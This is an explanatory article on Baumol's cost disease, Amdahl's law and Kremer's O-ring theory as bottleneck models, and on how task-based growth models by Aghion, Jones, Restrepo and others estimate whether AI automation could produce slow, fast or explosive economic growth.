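# Baumol's cost disease and bottleneck models of growth: the economic form of Amdahl's law

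## Amdahl's law, Baumol's cost disease and the O-ring theory

Amdahl's law is a formula from computer science for how much faster a whole job runs when only part of it speeds up. Baumol's cost disease is the tendency of services such as teaching and live music to become more expensive year after year, because their productivity hardly rises while productivity elsewhere in the economy keeps growing. The computer designer Gene Amdahl and the economist William Baumol published the two ideas separately in 1967, but the arithmetic is the same. When a result depends on several parts and only some of them improve, the others come to take up nearly all the time or money, and they limit the gains from further improvement. Economists call these lagging parts bottlenecks, or weak links.

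Since 2017, economists have used this arithmetic in models of growth under artificial intelligence (AI), beginning with Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In these task-based models, output comes from combining many tasks, each done by either people or machines. Some economists use them to argue that AI will raise growth only slowly while people still do a few essential tasks. Others think the same models allow explosive growth. Much of the disagreement is about what share of the work machines can take over and how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

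### Speeding up part of a job

Suppose a job takes ten hours, and nine of those hours go to work that a new machine can do. A machine ten times faster cuts the nine hours to 54 minutes, so the job takes just under two hours and runs 5.3 times faster than before. A machine a hundred times faster brings the gain to 9.2. An infinitely fast machine still leaves the tenth hour, and the gain stops at 10. In general, if a share s of the work becomes k times faster, then

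speedup = 1/((1−s) + s/k)

and however large k grows, the speedup never exceeds 1/(1−s).

Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against colleagues who expected the next advances to come from wiring many processors together. He estimated that 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs went to "data management housekeeping", a fraction that had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to be sequential, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before, so extra processors would not shorten it. He thought engineers might halve the 40% in a machine dedicated to one purpose, but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. A sequential share of 20% limits the speedup to 5 times, and a share of 13% limits it to about 7.5 times. Amdahl's own range was five to seven times. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

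Amdahl gave the argument only in words in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, and others later turned it into a formula.

Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size, and computer scientists have objected to that. Justin Rattner of Intel, in a note to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, pointed out that larger problems can make the sequential part negligible. A weather office with a thousand processors may well use them to run a much finer forecast rather than to finish the same forecast sooner. If nearly all the extra work is parallel, the speedup limit for the original forecast is a poor measure of what the office gains. Amdahl granted that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, but he warned of those that remained, "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks."

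### Two sectors and one labour force

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, wanted to explain why American cities kept running short of money. He divided the economy into two kinds of activity. In manufacturing, labour is only a means to the product. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours of labour went into it, so firms can keep cutting those hours. In teaching or live performance, the labour is more or less what people pay for. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and audiences would not welcome a cut to two. Baumol believed that an activity's technology determined which kind it was. He also called the division a matter of degree, and noted that the jet airliner had raised the productivity of a professor flying from New York to California to give a lecture.

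His model has one equation for each sector:

Y₁ = a·L₁ (stagnant)

Y₂ = b·L₂·e^(rt) (progressive)

Y is output, L is the number of workers, a and b are constants, and r is the yearly rate at which productivity grows in the progressive sector. Labour is the only cost. Workers can change sectors, so both sectors pay the same wage. Baumol assumed that this wage rises in step with productivity in the progressive sector, as W·e^(rt).

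In the progressive sector, wages and productivity rise at the same rate, so the cost of a unit of output stays at W/b. In the stagnant sector, productivity is constant, so the unit cost is W·e^(rt)/a and grows without limit. The wage rule affects only the general price level, since the ratio of the two costs is (b/a)·e^(rt) whatever wages do. An orchestra's costs rise even if its musicians become no less efficient, because it has to pay them enough to keep them from taking other jobs, where wages rise every year.

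Buyers decide what follows. If they keep spending the same proportion of their money on each sector, they get relatively less and less of the stagnant product, and Baumol saw this happening to large private houses and to fine handmade pottery. But people may want the two outputs in a fixed ratio, or a government may subsidise the stagnant one to keep the ratio up. Baumol had education, hospitals and police in mind, and they filled the budgets of the cities he was worried about. Workers then have to move. A fixed output ratio means that L₁ = K·L₂·e^(rt) for some constant K, and with a total labour force L this gives

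L₁ = L·K·e^(rt)/(1 + K·e^(rt))

which approaches L as time passes. The growth rate of total output is r/(1 + K·e^(rt)), and it falls towards zero, because zero is the rate at which productivity grows in the stagnant sector. If that sector improved at some slow rate instead, overall growth would fall to the slow rate.

The case K = 1 starts with half the workers in each sector. With productivity in the progressive sector growing at 2% a year, Baumol's equations give these figures:

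| Year | Workers in the stagnant sector | Growth of total output per year | Total output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00% | 1.00 |
| 50 | 73% | 0.54% | 1.46 |
| 100 | 88% | 0.24% | 1.76 |
| 200 | 98% | 0.04% | 1.96 |

Output eventually doubles, then stops growing. The economy ends up with twice as many concerts and air conditioners, and almost all its workers produce concerts.

Amdahl's formula gives exactly the same numbers. If k is e^(rt), the factor by which productivity in the progressive sector has grown, then total output relative to its starting level is 2k/(1 + k). This equals 1/(½ + ½/k), which is Amdahl's speedup with s = ½. The formulas also match exactly for any other K, with s equal to 1/(1 + K), the share of workers who start out in the progressive sector. Both Amdahl and Baumol assumed that the parts must come in fixed proportions, though Amdahl counted a program's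 running time and Baumol a nation's workers.

The gloomy result depends on that assumption, and Baumol did not claim that it holds for every service. Statistics on services also make his account hard to check. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, a later review of the model, discusses the difficulty of measuring the productivity of services and the fact that many services are inputs to other industries. A sector may look stagnant partly because statisticians cannot measure its improvement. William Nordhaus later tested Baumol's propositions on industry data.

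### Mistakes that multiply

Baumol's sectors differ in how much a worker can produce. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, looked at how well each worker does a task. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunction. Kremer considered a product that takes n tasks, and gave each worker a quality q, the fraction of the product's maximum value that survives that worker's contribution. A q of 0.95 might describe someone who ruins the product one time in twenty, or someone who always takes 5% off its value. Expected output is

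E(y) = k^α·(q₁·q₂·…·qₙ)·n·B

where k here stands for capital, α for how strongly output responds to capital, and B for output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes a mistake.

Because the qualities multiply, small flaws in individual tasks can greatly reduce output. Ten tasks that each go right 90% of the time all go right together only 35% of the time. Raising every worker's quality from 0.90 to 0.95 increases that to 60%, so a gain in skill of about 6% raises output by more than 70%. Kremer used this to help explain why productivity differs so much between rich and poor countries when workers' skills seem to differ far less. Multiplication also makes a worker's skill more valuable when the other workers are skilled. Perfecting one of the ten tasks adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of success if the rest stay at 0.90, but 10 points if the other nine are already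 perfect. Firms with skilled staff therefore bid the most for further skilled staff, and in Kremer's equilibrium workers of equal skill end up in the same firms.

Now suppose that machines do nine of the ten tasks perfectly and a person still does the tenth at 0.90. The product succeeds 90% of the time, up from 35%, and further work on those nine tasks cannot raise that rate. This ceiling has a different cause from Baumol's. In Baumol's model, productivity in the progressive sector can grow indefinitely, and the ceiling comes from the need for fixed proportions. In Kremer's function, doubling any one q would double output however badly the other tasks were done, so output would have no ceiling if q could keep rising. The ceiling exists because q is a fraction of the maximum value and cannot exceed 1.

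The remedy for a bottleneck also differs between the models. In Baumol's model, more workers move into the bottleneck sector. Kremer assumed that extra workers cannot make up for low skill within a single production process, so that two mediocre chefs, for example, cannot replace one good one.

### Workers who concentrate on what is left

Kremer assigned each worker one task and took the worker's quality as given. But in most jobs one person does many tasks, and does each better with more time. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, kept Kremer's multiplication but let the worker divide a fixed number of hours among the tasks that are not automated.

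The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the model step by step. A worker has h hours for n tasks, and the quality of a task is a times the hours spent on it. Spread evenly, the hours give each task a quality of a·h/n, and output is (a·h/n)^n. A firm then has machines do m of the tasks at quality θ. The worker now has h/(n−m) hours for each remaining task, and output becomes

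θ^m·(a·h/(n−m))^(n−m)

If a worker has ten hours for ten tasks and the firm automates five, the worker can spend two hours instead of one on each of the other five. This doubles the quality of each, which multiplies output by 2⁵, or 32. The firm would therefore break even if the machines did their five tasks half as well as the worker used to, and gain if they did any better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. It explains one of their main results, that a worker's income can rise under partial automation because the tasks people still do become more valuable. They also find that firms may need to automate several tasks at once or none, even while the machines improve smoothly.

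The factor of 32 assumes that quality rises in proportion to time, with no upper limit. If quality is capped at 1, as in Kremer's model, a worker who already does each task at 0.90 can gain at most 11% per task by focusing, or about 70% over five tasks. The focus effect should therefore be large where people are rushed and small where their work is already nearly perfect. It also ends once machines do every task. For this reason, Imas worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who have seven or eight distinct tasks.

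Automating tasks may not free workers' time so readily, either. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper, studies jobs in which doing one task makes a person better at related ones. In its analysis, automating the first few tasks in a related cluster adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. For example, a lawyer who stops reading contracts may get worse at negotiating them. The larger gains come when machines take over the remaining tasks in the cluster.

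### How easily one task replaces another

The fixed proportions in Amdahl's and Baumol's models are an extreme case. People who find concert tickets too expensive can listen to recordings, and Baumol himself mentioned the mass media as a close substitute for live performance whose productivity had risen spectacularly. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is 0, they do not adjust at all. When σ is below 1, every task is essential: if some tasks are scarce, total output stays finite even with unlimited amounts of the others. When σ is 1 or more, scarcity of one task no longer puts an upper limit on total output.

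A general formula follows from this. Divide all tasks into a group that will improve, with a share s of total spending at the start, and a group that will not, with the remaining 1−s. If X₂ is the output of the improving group and X₁ that of the other, the standard production function with a constant elasticity is

Y = ((1−s)^(1/σ)·X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + s^(1/σ)·X₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Let there be one unit of labour in all, with L₁ in the unimproved tasks and L₂ in the others, so that X₁ = L₁ and X₂ = k·L₂. Before anything improves, k is 1, the best division puts s of the labour in the second group, and Y is 1. When k rises, the second group's output becomes k times cheaper. Buyers raise its quantity relative to the first group's by a factor of k^σ, while each unit needs only 1/k as much labour. The two effects together give

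L₂/L₁ = (s/(1−s))·k^(σ−1)

For σ below 1 this ratio shrinks as k grows, which is Baumol's migration of workers to the stagnant sector. Putting the new division of labour back into the production function gives the gain in total output:

gain = ((1−s) + s·k^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

When σ = 0, this is Amdahl's law. For any σ below 1, the term k^(σ−1) approaches zero as k grows, and the gain approaches a ceiling of (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)). The exponent is undefined at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 the gain approaches k^s, which has no ceiling. The table shows the gain when 90% of the work improves.

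| Speedup k | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 28 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 61 | 501 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |

At a tenfold speedup, the gains in the three columns are close, so it would be hard to infer σ from the gain in output alone. At a thousandfold speedup, the largest gain is fifty times the smallest. Arguments about very capable AI concern the larger speedups in the lower rows.

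Baumol's paper covers both ends of the table. When he fixes the ratio of the two sectors' outputs, σ = 0. When buyers spend a constant proportion on each sector, σ = 1, and the ceiling no longer applies because the stagnant sector's output shrinks relative to everything else. Kremer's product of qualities also has σ = 1, so it needs the cap on q to produce a limit. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, credit Kremer with the idea of weak links, but the weak links in their own model come from setting σ below 1 and need no cap on quality.

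The share s is a share of spending, and for many striking technologies it is small. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. In slides for a 2026 reunion at Stanford, Charles Jones estimated that infinite software would make Americans 2% richer. Amdahl's formula gives the same gain, since 1/0.98 ≈ 1.02. Even at σ = 0.5, the formula gives a gain of only 4%.

Counting the tasks that AI can do is a poor way to estimate s. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in fixed proportions, the σ = 0 case, and lets firms give AI whole runs of adjacent steps. A firm may then give AI a step that a person does better, because the step lies in the middle of such a run. Two workflows with the same number of steps suited to AI can yield different savings, depending on whether those steps are adjacent. In the paper's data on existing automation,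 AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones, which is consistent with the model.

The general formula also assumes that the people and money freed by automation all move to wherever they are most useful. Without this reallocation, the ceiling drops to (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), which is lower by a factor of 1/(1−s). At σ = 0 there is then no gain at all, since more of one input is useless without more of the other. In a calculation by Jones, described on the blog Conversable Economist (2026), AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The formula without reallocation gives the same figure for s = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, but with full reallocation the gain is 138%. The full 138% would require the office workers whom AI replaced to become as good at physical work as the people who already do it.

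## Growth models in which some tasks are not automated

The ceilings in the previous section come from a single improvement to a fixed set of tasks. In a real economy, firms keep automating and invest part of their income in more machines. Aghion and colleagues added both processes to Baumol's arithmetic.

In a model by the economist Joseph Zeira, σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, equals 1. Capital's share of income equals the share of tasks that machines do, and long-run growth per person is g/(1−α), where g is the growth rate of technology and α is capital's share. If technology improves by 1% a year, raising capital's share from a third to a half lifts growth from 1.5% to 2%. Two centuries of automation should therefore have raised both growth and capital's share, but both were roughly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Later work on models in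 which some tasks are not automated started from this puzzle.

### Automation against falling prices

Setting σ below 1 offers a way out. In Aghion and colleagues' model, machines do a share β of all tasks and people do the rest. Each automated task gets K/β units of capital, each remaining task gets L/(1−β) units of labour, and output is

Y = A·(β·(K/β)^ρ + (1−β)·(L/(1−β))^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

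where A is the general level of technology. Income then divides in the ratio

capital income / labour income = (β/(1−β))^(1/σ) · (L/K)^((1−σ)/σ)

Automation raises the first factor. The second factor falls as capital accumulates, because automated goods get cheaper and buyers don't buy enough more of them to offset the lower price. Suppose σ is 0.5, machines do half the tasks, and there are two units of capital per worker. Capital then earns a third of all income. If capital per worker quadruples with no further automation, capital's share falls to a ninth. If firms also raise β, the share of tasks automated, from a half to two thirds, capital's share stays at a third.

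In the paper's best-known simulation, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The automated share of tasks, β, approaches 100%, and growth settles at a steady rate. Capital's share of income rises from zero to about a third, so people still earn about two thirds of income while doing almost none of the tasks.

Growth continues because a fixed workforce concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, much as Gans and Goldfarb's worker does within one job. The effect is the same as multiplying the workforce by

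C = (1−β)^(−1/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year makes C grow by 2% a year, which is the rate in the simulation. At that pace, machines do 63% of tasks after a century.

The figure of one third depends on the chosen parameters. In the limit, capital's share equals (K/Y)^(−(1−σ)/σ). A capital stock worth three years of output gives a share of one third when σ is 0.5, but 76% when σ is 0.8. If firms automate fast enough relative to the rate of investment, capital's share goes to 100%.

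The simulation also leaves out every kind of technical progress except automation, which Aghion and colleagues themselves thought too extreme. Machines also improve at tasks they already do, as when farmers went from the plough to the tractor to the combine harvester. When the model includes such improvements, growth, capital's share, or both generally rise over time. In a second simulation, automation proceeds at the pace that keeps capital's share constant, and growth accelerates. A third alternates thirty years of automation with thirty years without it, and for a while produces a high capital share with slow growth, roughly the recent American pattern.

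### Automating research

AI may also do research, which would change how fast A itself grows. Aghion and colleagues gave the idea production function the same structure as the one for goods. When machines are plentiful and σ is below 1, the scarce researchers set the pace, and new ideas arrive at a rate of about

dA/dt = A^φ·C·S

where S is the number of researchers and φ measures how existing knowledge affects further discovery. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, C·S/A^(1−φ).

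If firms automate half of all research tasks and then stop, with σ at 0.5, C rises from 1 to 4 and technology at first grows four times as fast. As long as φ is below 1, the faster rise in A then brings the growth rate back down to its earlier level, at which A^(1−φ) grows as fast as the number of researchers. If φ is 0 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology ends up four times as advanced as it would have been without the automation, and still grows by 1% a year.

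Continuing automation has a lasting effect because C keeps growing. The long-run growth rate becomes

(growth of C + growth of S)/(1−φ)

If C grows by 2% a year, the 1% in the example becomes 3%. Growth can continue even if the number of researchers never rises, provided there is enough capital for the newly automated tasks.

### Two types of explosion

Nothing described so far produces runaway growth. Aghion and colleagues distinguished two forms it could take. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

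Full automation of goods production leads to Type I. Labour drops out of the production function, leaving Y = A·K, and output grows at the rate

g + s·A − δ

where s is here the share of output invested and δ the rate at which capital wears out. Take s = 20%, δ = 5%, g = 1% and an A of 0.5. Growth is then 6% a year. By the time A has doubled, it is 16%.

Full automation of research can lead to a Type II singularity. Better technology raises output, some of the output buys more machines, and the machines produce better technology. The simplest version of this loop is dA/dt = c·A^(1+φ), where A is the level of technology and c is a constant. A reaches infinity in finite time whenever φ is above 0. If φ is 1 and technology initially grows by 2% a year, the growth rate reaches 4% in year 25 and 20% in year 45, and A becomes infinite in year 50.

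Both cases require machines to do every task if σ is below 1. At σ = 1, partial automation can be enough. Let α be the automated share of goods production, b the automated share of research, and η the percentage by which output rises when A rises by 1%. A Type II explosion follows if

γ = (η/(1−α))·(b/(1−φ)) > 1

The first factor is how much a 1% gain in technology eventually adds to capital, and the second is how much a 1% gain in capital eventually adds to technology. If α, b and φ are all a half and η is 1, a 1% gain in technology eventually adds enough capital to raise technology by another 2%, even though people still do half of everything. The economist Philip Trammell found and fixed an error in the published proof of this result, but the condition did not change. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, later posted a shorter proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

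These equations treat the feedback as continuous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) instead models it as a series of rounds, such as designing and training the next AI system, each of which takes time. If rounds have a minimum duration, only finitely many fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can then still be faster than exponential, but a true singularity is impossible. Such growth could still be alarmingly rapid, so it may differ less from a singularity in practice than it does mathematically.

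### What could hold growth back

Aghion and colleagues raised several objections to their own examples. The simplest is that some essential tasks may be impossible to automate. With σ below 1, even a few such tasks rule out the growth explosions that depend on production without labour.

Ideas may also get harder to find, partly because human researchers have to learn more and more before they reach the frontier. An AI might avoid that problem. But if the easy discoveries are running out, a better researcher would not change which discoveries are left. In the simple equation above, φ would then be zero or negative, and growth would not accelerate.

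*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) illustrates the size of this effect with an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and others that research effort in the American economy has to grow by about 3% a year for technology to grow by 1%. If machines did all the research and people still limited the production of goods, a 1% gain in technology would finance about 1% more research capital. That would raise technology by only another third of 1%, so the feedback would die out. In semiconductors, however, efficiency grew about five times as fast as the research workforce, so each gain would lead to another about five times as large, if none of the progress came from other industries. Estimates of this ratio for AI software are also above one, the break-even value. This objection therefore looks strong for the economy as a whole and much weaker for the technologies closest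 to AI.

Even where the feedback dies out, the temporary gain could be large. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with software as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

Physical limits could constrain even a superintelligence. If it raised productivity to infinity in some tasks but could barely improve others, then with σ below 1 the others would limit output. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated. Power plants have become only modestly more efficient over that period, and Carnot's theorem caps the share of heat that any engine can turn into work. Aghion and colleagues also modelled the objection that people have little reason to pay for the human part of research if each invention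 is displaced almost at once by the next.

How much a physical limit matters depends on how far away it is and how easily producers can work around it. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can do all the work and a fixed resource such as land keeps a 5% share of income. Growth is then 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with 1.5 times when capital earns a third of income. If technology improved by 1% a year, growth would rise from 1.5% to 20% a year, but the fixed supply of land would prevent an explosion. If σ between land and everything else were below 1, land would eventually stop growth, though this could take a long time because land's share is so small today.

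### When machines can do every kind of work

In Aghion and colleagues' first simulation, people always have some essential task left, and its scarcity keeps their wages high. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens when AI can do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and computing power grows without limit.

He calls work a bottleneck if output cannot grow forever unless the amount of that work also grows or its marginal value rises without limit. His examples are producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. He calls work supplementary if the economy can grow while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price doesn't soar. He suggests hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics as examples.

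Restrepo shows that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If only people did one such task, an extra hour of it would become more valuable as the rest of the economy grew, because the number of people is limited. The task requires only a finite amount of computing power, so the value of that hour would eventually exceed the cost of automating it. Supplementary work may stay with people because its value may never rise that far.

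Once machines do all the bottleneck work, output grows in line with computing power. A worker's wage is limited to the value of the computing power that could replace them, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain. At that upper figure, ten billion people would be equivalent to 10²⁸ operations per second, and in an economy with 10³⁰ they would earn at most about 1% of income. Total wages would still be at least as high as before AI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs.

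Restrepo assumes that machines can do every essential task, so his result does not refute the earlier bottleneck models. It shows that an essential task need not remain a bottleneck forever. A high price for human work is also a reason to automate it. However, the theorem does not specify when a bottleneck will end, and a task that needs an enormous amount of computing power could limit growth for a long time. The theorem also does not imply explosive growth, because growth would accelerate only if the growth of computing power did. When AI does science as well, output grows at (1 + 1/d) times the growth rate of computing power, where d measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If d is 3 and computing power grows by 30% a year, the economy grows by 40% a year.

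### How fast automation has to advance

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help one another. Better chips, for example, make software research more productive. The model has two feedback loops: a technological one between sectors, and an economic one in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to research.

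In a simulation based on trends in AI progress and without bottlenecks, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation advances fast enough. The bottlenecks would be in the other sectors, where people still do 95% of the work, because software research has no human tasks left.

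The formula for capital's share shows why speed matters. At σ = 1, machines that do 5% of research tasks account for 5% of research spending however numerous they become. When σ is below 1, their share shrinks as they multiply, and the feedback weakens with it. To keep the share constant, the ratio of automated to remaining tasks, β/(1−β), has to grow by the factor by which machines per researcher have grown, raised to the power 1−σ. Starting from 5% of both tasks and spending, this requires:

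| Growth in machines per researcher | Automated share needed, σ = 0.5 | Automated share needed, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 34% | 68% |
| 10,000 times | 84% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 times | 98% | 99.97% |

According to Trammell and Korinek, the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months, or a hundredfold in five and a half years. With σ at 0.5 and a constant number of researchers, the share of research tasks automated in the other sectors would have to rise from 5% to 34% in that time just to keep the feedback at its original strength.

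A singularity would require still more automation, with machines taking over the last essential task by the date it occurs. In Aghion and colleagues' research equation, the combined input of machines and people can never exceed C·S, so it stays finite until β reaches 100%. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year is too slow, because C then grows only exponentially.

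## What past automation shows about the size of the limit

The growth models leave open how easily one task replaces another and how quickly firms automate the tasks that people still do. Economists have tried to measure both from American history. In *Baumol's Diseases* (2006; journal version 2008), Nordhaus studied US industries from 1948 to 2001 and confirmed much of Baumol's account. Industries with little technical progress had rising relative prices and falling relative output. As their share of the economy grew, overall productivity growth slowed.

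The effect seems to have been mild. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, published in a journal in 2021), Nordhaus used data on 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929. People tended to spend a slightly smaller share of their money on the categories whose prices fell fastest, as they would with σ below 1. These shifts lowered consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

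Nordhaus mainly wanted to know whether computers could make growth explode. They can if σ between computers and other inputs is above 1. In one simulation with σ at 1.25 and computers improving by 10% a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Nordhaus ran six tests for early signs of this in American data up to about 2014. Productivity growth had not accelerated, capital per unit of output was not rising, and there was no hidden surge in industries that use computers. Estimates of σ between capital and labour were too close to 1 to show whether it was above 1.

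Two tests were weakly positive, because capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in the capital stock were both rising. At their recent pace, these shares would take about a century to reach the levels at which growth passes 20% a year. But a straight-line projection is a poor way to date a growth explosion, because change would speed up as the explosion approached.

### Computers everywhere

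Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. Computers' share of income in American private business rose to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti take this as a sign that σ is below 1, since computers' share fell with their price even though businesses used far more of them.

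The fall in the income share is surprisingly small, though. Nordhaus estimated that the cost of computing dropped by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, or about a thousandfold every nine years. With σ at 0.3, a thousandfold drop would cut spending on computers relative to everything else by a factor of about 125, if computers kept doing the same tasks. Either businesses gave computers many new tasks or σ is much closer to 1, and we can't tell which from the income share alone.

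Growth in income per person has stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car and the internet. Jones suggests in slides from May 2026 that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the latest such invention.

The newest figures do not show a break with that record. American output per hour outside farming rose 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a faster annual rate of 3.6% for the third quarter of 2026, but only 0.3% in manufacturing. The yearly figure is the better guide because quarterly figures are volatile.

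### How much of past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure automation directly. They used official accounts for American private business from 1950 to 2023, and for five industries over similar or shorter periods. In their model, a firm automates a task when the cost of using machines falls to the cost of using people, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving at the task faster than people would have.

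No official statistics show when firms automated which tasks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one by decade. They call this measurement "heroic". By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year on average.

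According to the accounts, technical progress raised the effective amount of labour by 2.3% a year. Part of that rise came from people concentrating on fewer tasks, which is the effect C in Aghion and colleagues' model. With σ at 0.3, automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year makes C grow by 1.7/(1−0.3), or 2.4% a year. This leaves about −0.1% a year for people getting better at their tasks and for all other progress. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so the faster improvement of machines must have added 1.3 points. Machines earned about 35% of income, so they must have improved at their tasks faster than people did by 1.3/0.35, or a little under 4 percentage points a year. With unrounded inputs, the difference is 3.6 points.

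That figure is a minimum if the tasks firms automated took, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks they left to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work that is hard for people, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines. In the five industries, the minimum gap ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computer manufacturing.

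Jones and Tonetti then imagine that firms stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero, and better machines hardly raise output any more. TFP growth drops from 1.2% a year to about 0.2%, a fall of 87%. Stopping in 1987 would have cut later TFP growth by 57% in the car industry, 50% in both retail and software, and 20% in computer manufacturing. They assume that inventors would have kept improving machines just as fast with no new tasks to automate, though they think research would probably have shifted.

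The results for private business change a good deal with the inputs:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, half the automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum gap between machines and people (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Minimum TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen.

The last column, which assumes that firms automated at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, is the most worrying. In that case, concentration on fewer tasks explains only 1.2 of the 2.3 points, leaving 1.1 points, nearly all of TFP growth, for people getting better and for other progress. Multiplying a gap of 0.1 points by a capital share of at most 42% would make the guaranteed loss from freezing automation about 0.04 points a year. The true gap could still be larger, but these data would no longer show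 it. The main finding therefore depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of how much work firms automated decades ago.

The estimates also changed between drafts. In February 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the gap at 5 points or more, using a slightly different definition. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their talk that month, attributes about half of past growth to automation. Jones and Tonetti labelled the March draft, which gives the 87% figure, preliminary.

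The choice of σ has better support. A literature survey puts the average elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and two recent papers put it between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as an upper limit for σ because firms can also automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. For the same reason, Nordhaus's estimate of about 1 is compatible with a σ of 0.3, but also with much higher values.

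### Infinitely productive machines

To show how much σ matters, Jones and Tonetti imagine that AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks. The formula without reallocation gives the 2% gain from infinite software when σ is 0.5, but only 0.9% when σ is 0.3.

Their second example is all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. With σ at 0.3, GDP rises by about 19%, though they give the figure as 18%.

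The gain is so small partly because the cognitive workers whom AI replaces produce nothing from then on. With full reallocation, and if the freed workers were equally productive in the remaining tasks, output would be another 1.5 times higher:

| σ | Other tasks unchanged | Full reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% | 72% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 406% |

The 78% gain is probably too high for the first few years. It requires extra machines as well as extra people, because machines do half of the remaining work by value. If the stock of machines stayed the same and the freed workers could move only into the remaining human tasks, the gain would be about 48%.

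All of these are one-off gains. Spread over ten years, a gain of 18% would add less than 2 percentage points a year to growth, and a gain of 78% would add about 6. Growth that much faster would be extraordinary by historical standards.

### Two forecasts

In Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, automation continues, with the same feedback between research and output as in the earlier growth models. New ideas improve machines faster than they improve people. Two versions of the model differ mainly in how fast machines improve.

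If AI continues past patterns, machines will keep improving at their work 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they did in private business. In the model, growth then rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%. Whether machines can eventually do every task makes almost no difference for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes if they can, but if 3% of tasks always need people, it falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at their work.

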